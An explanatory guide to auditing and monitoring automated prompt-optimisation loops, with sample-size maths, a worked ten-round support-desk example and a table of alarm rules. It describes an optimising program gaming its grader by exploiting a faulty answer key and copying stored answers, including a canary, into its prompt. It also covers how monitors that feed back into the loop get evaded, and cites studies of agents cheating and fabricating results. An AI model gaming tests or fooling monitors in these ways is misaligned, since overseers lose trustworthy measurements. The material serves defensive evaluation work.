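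Even a very small audit is informative when faults are common. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* cites an audit by MLR-Bench, a benchmark of AI research agents, that found fabricated or invalid results in eight of ten tasks. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 44% to 97%. That interval is very wide, but even a rate of 44% would be unacceptable.

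### Comparing two versions

Detecting a decline takes many more samples than ruling out a high fault rate. Suppose the old version passes 90% of cases and the new one 85%, and the team reviews separate random samples from each. A conventional test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning that it detects the difference in 80% of audits. The number of cases needed per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

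The test needs about 1,360 independent cases across the two versions. With only 100 per version, it would detect the decline about one time in five.

A paired comparison runs both versions on the same cases, so neither version can score higher by drawing easier messages. Cases that both versions pass or both fail don't affect the difference between them. If the new version breaks 7% of cases and fixes 2%, for the same net fall of five points, about 280 cases are enough for 80% power.

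Pairing saves more cases when the versions agree more often. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on 22% of cases, and the test would need about 690 cases, so pairing would not reduce the number of cases per version. Successive prompts usually have much in common, which makes pairing worthwhile.

*Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, uses the exact McNemar test to compare conditions on the same tasks. The test counts only the cases where the results differ and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. If a new prompt breaks 20 messages and fixes 6, that probability is about 1%.

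For the support desk, pairing also saves reviewers' time. If both prompts put a message in the same category, they are both right or both wrong, and nobody needs to read it for this comparison. Of the 280 messages, reviewers would need to read only the 25 or so where only one prompt is right, plus any where the prompts make different mistakes.

### Agreement between the score and the audit

Repeated audits also show whether higher scores still go with better quality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this relationship at the start, then again on a schedule and whenever optimisation pressure changes substantially. A switch to a cheaper model is another good time to check, because in *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found that less capable models had larger gaps between visible and hidden results.

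The warning sign is a proxy score that rises while its relationship with audited quality weakens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to stop releasing new versions until they know the cause, which could be exploitation of the score, a change in how reviewers label cases, a change in the incoming work, or faulty measurement.

The correlation between score and quality can weaken even when the grader is as good as before. Early versions may score between 40 and 90, but after many rounds of selection, the surviving versions may all score between 85 and 92. Within that narrow range, real differences in quality are small, and other variation hides them.

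Let r be the original correlation, and let u be the new standard deviation of the scores divided by the old one. If the line relating quality to score and the scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Suppose the correlation between score and quality is r = 0.8 before selection, and selecting on the score shrinks its standard deviation to u = 0.3 times the original. The correlation among the selected outputs then falls to 0.37. A one-point rise in the score still predicts the same rise in quality, but a team might see the lower correlation and conclude that the metric had failed.

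A team can avoid this false alarm by keeping a fixed group of old versions, including some poor ones, and grading and auditing them again whenever it measures the correlation. It can also use the early versions to fit a line that predicts audited quality from score, then check whether later versions repeatedly fall below that line by more than the audit's sampling error. If they do, new versions are scoring higher than their quality warrants. The line needs early data that covers a reasonable range of scores, and it may not apply far beyond that range.

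### Ten rounds at the support desk

The figures in this example are invented. Every accepted prompt goes live. The proxy and held-out scores each come from 100 messages. Reviewers audit 300 random live messages in each round, and the desk counts all the live messages that the prompt sends to the delivery team. A separate canary case doesn't count towards any score.

| Round | Proxy score | Held-out score | Audited quality | Sent to delivery | Canary passed |
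|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 69 | 68% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 73 | 72 | 71% | 21% | No |
| 3 | 75 | 74 | 73% | 20% | No |
| 4 | 77 | 75 | 74% | 20% | No |
| 5 | 79 | 75 | 74% | 20% | No |
| 6 | 81 | 76 | 74% | 20% | No |
| 7 | 83 | 79 | 72% | 22% | No |
| 8 | 85 | 82 | 70% | 24% | No |
| 9 | 95 | 83 | 70% | 24% | Yes |
| 10 | 96 | 84 | 69% | 25% | Yes |

In rounds 5 and 6, the prompt overfits the training messages. In rounds 7 and 8, it starts sending refund requests to the delivery team, because the answer key for both sets of messages contains that mistake. In round 9, the program finds stored answers and copies them into the prompt, including the canary's.

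| Monitor | Alarm rule | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score, round by round | Proxy score rises, held-out score doesn't | Round 5 |
| Held-out score, since round 1 | Proxy gain exceeds held-out gain by more than 3 points | Round 6 |
| Audit compared with proxy | Proxy gain since round 1 exceeds audited gain by more than 7.3 points | Round 7 |
| Proxy–audit correlation | Below 0.5 over the last five rounds | Round 7 |
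| Output distribution | Delivery share differs from its average in rounds 1–5 by more than 3 points | Round 8 |
| Jump | Gain exceeds three times the average earlier gain | Round 9 |
| Canary | Any pass | Round 9 |
| Audit alone | Quality falls more than 7.3 points below its peak | None |

The held-out rules give the earliest warnings but later become misleading. PROCTOR's rule raises no alarm after round 5. Because the faulty answer key raises both scores, the gap between their gains since round 1 shrinks from 4 points in round 6 to 2 in round 8, while quality falls. An operator who relied on the held-out set would think the problem was going away.

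The 7.3-point limit is the approximate 95% margin for the difference between two audits of 300 messages each. Quality falls five points from its peak, which is within that margin, so the audits alone don't establish a decline, even though they cover 3,000 messages in total. Auditing versions 6 and 10 on the same messages would be more sensitive.

The correlation over the last five rounds falls from 0.85 in round 6 to −0.35 in round 7. This drop is weak evidence because audited quality varies by only two points over those rounds, and each audit has a standard error of about 2.5 points. By round 8 the correlation is −0.88, which is harder to attribute to chance.

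### When a monitor becomes a target

An alarm that stops the run and calls an engineer puts little optimisation pressure on the monitor. If the pipeline instead rejects the candidate, sends the reason for the alarm to the model that writes the changes and has it try again, the monitor becomes part of the test that candidates are optimised to pass. If the alarm misses one exploit in ten and the pipeline tries 22 different exploits, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent.

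More detailed feedback makes the search easier, and in Guo et al.'s Atari study, revealing the hidden audit's scores led to worse results for most models. He et al. gave only a notice without scores and used the blind set to check whether the loop had adapted to the audit. The share of the gain that carried over was about 6–8% lower on the blind set than on the audit set, whether or not a method used the audit, which suggests that the loops had not adapted noticeably. Their program restored an earlier version fewer than three times per run on average, so the result may not apply to a monitor that intervenes in every round.

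*EPISTEME* avoided this feedback by recording its findings without letting them influence the agent. That keeps the measurement independent, but it can't prevent a bad version from going live. People can also turn a monitor into a target without meaning to. If an engineer keeps adjusting the pipeline until the alarm stops, the final version may still be bad in a way the monitor doesn't detect. It was reasonable for the loop in *A-Evolve-Training* to start using its external measure, but after that the measure was no longer an independent check.

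Wahi therefore recommends a final evaluation set that plays no part in development. The operator should use it rarely and replace it once its results have influenced a later version.

### What monitoring costs

Checks for jumps, odd distributions and canary passes mostly use results that the pipeline already produces, so they require almost no extra work and can run in every round.

Held-out tests require extra computation. If every case in Wahi's hundred-case run used the same number of tokens, the 19 held-out cases would account for about 8.5 million of the 45 million evaluation tokens, raising token use 23% above that of the training cases alone. Testing less often reduces this overhead. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the complete system, including an audit every ten rounds, added about 1.4% to the running time.

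Human audits usually take the most time. If a reviewer needs two minutes per message, checking 60 messages takes two hours, and comparing two versions on separate samples of 680 messages each takes about 45 hours. The paired comparison takes about an hour if reviewers read only around 30 messages where the prompts disagree. The desk could use this comparison before each major release and save larger audits for unexplained alarms.

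A team can also pay for an attack on its own evaluation. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests giving an agent a budget, such as $10,000, and telling it to cheat. If the agent fails, cheating probably costs more than that budget, though the evaluation may still be insecure. The team should run the attack in an isolated copy of the evaluation and keep the attacker's logs from the pipeline, which could learn from them which exploits worked.
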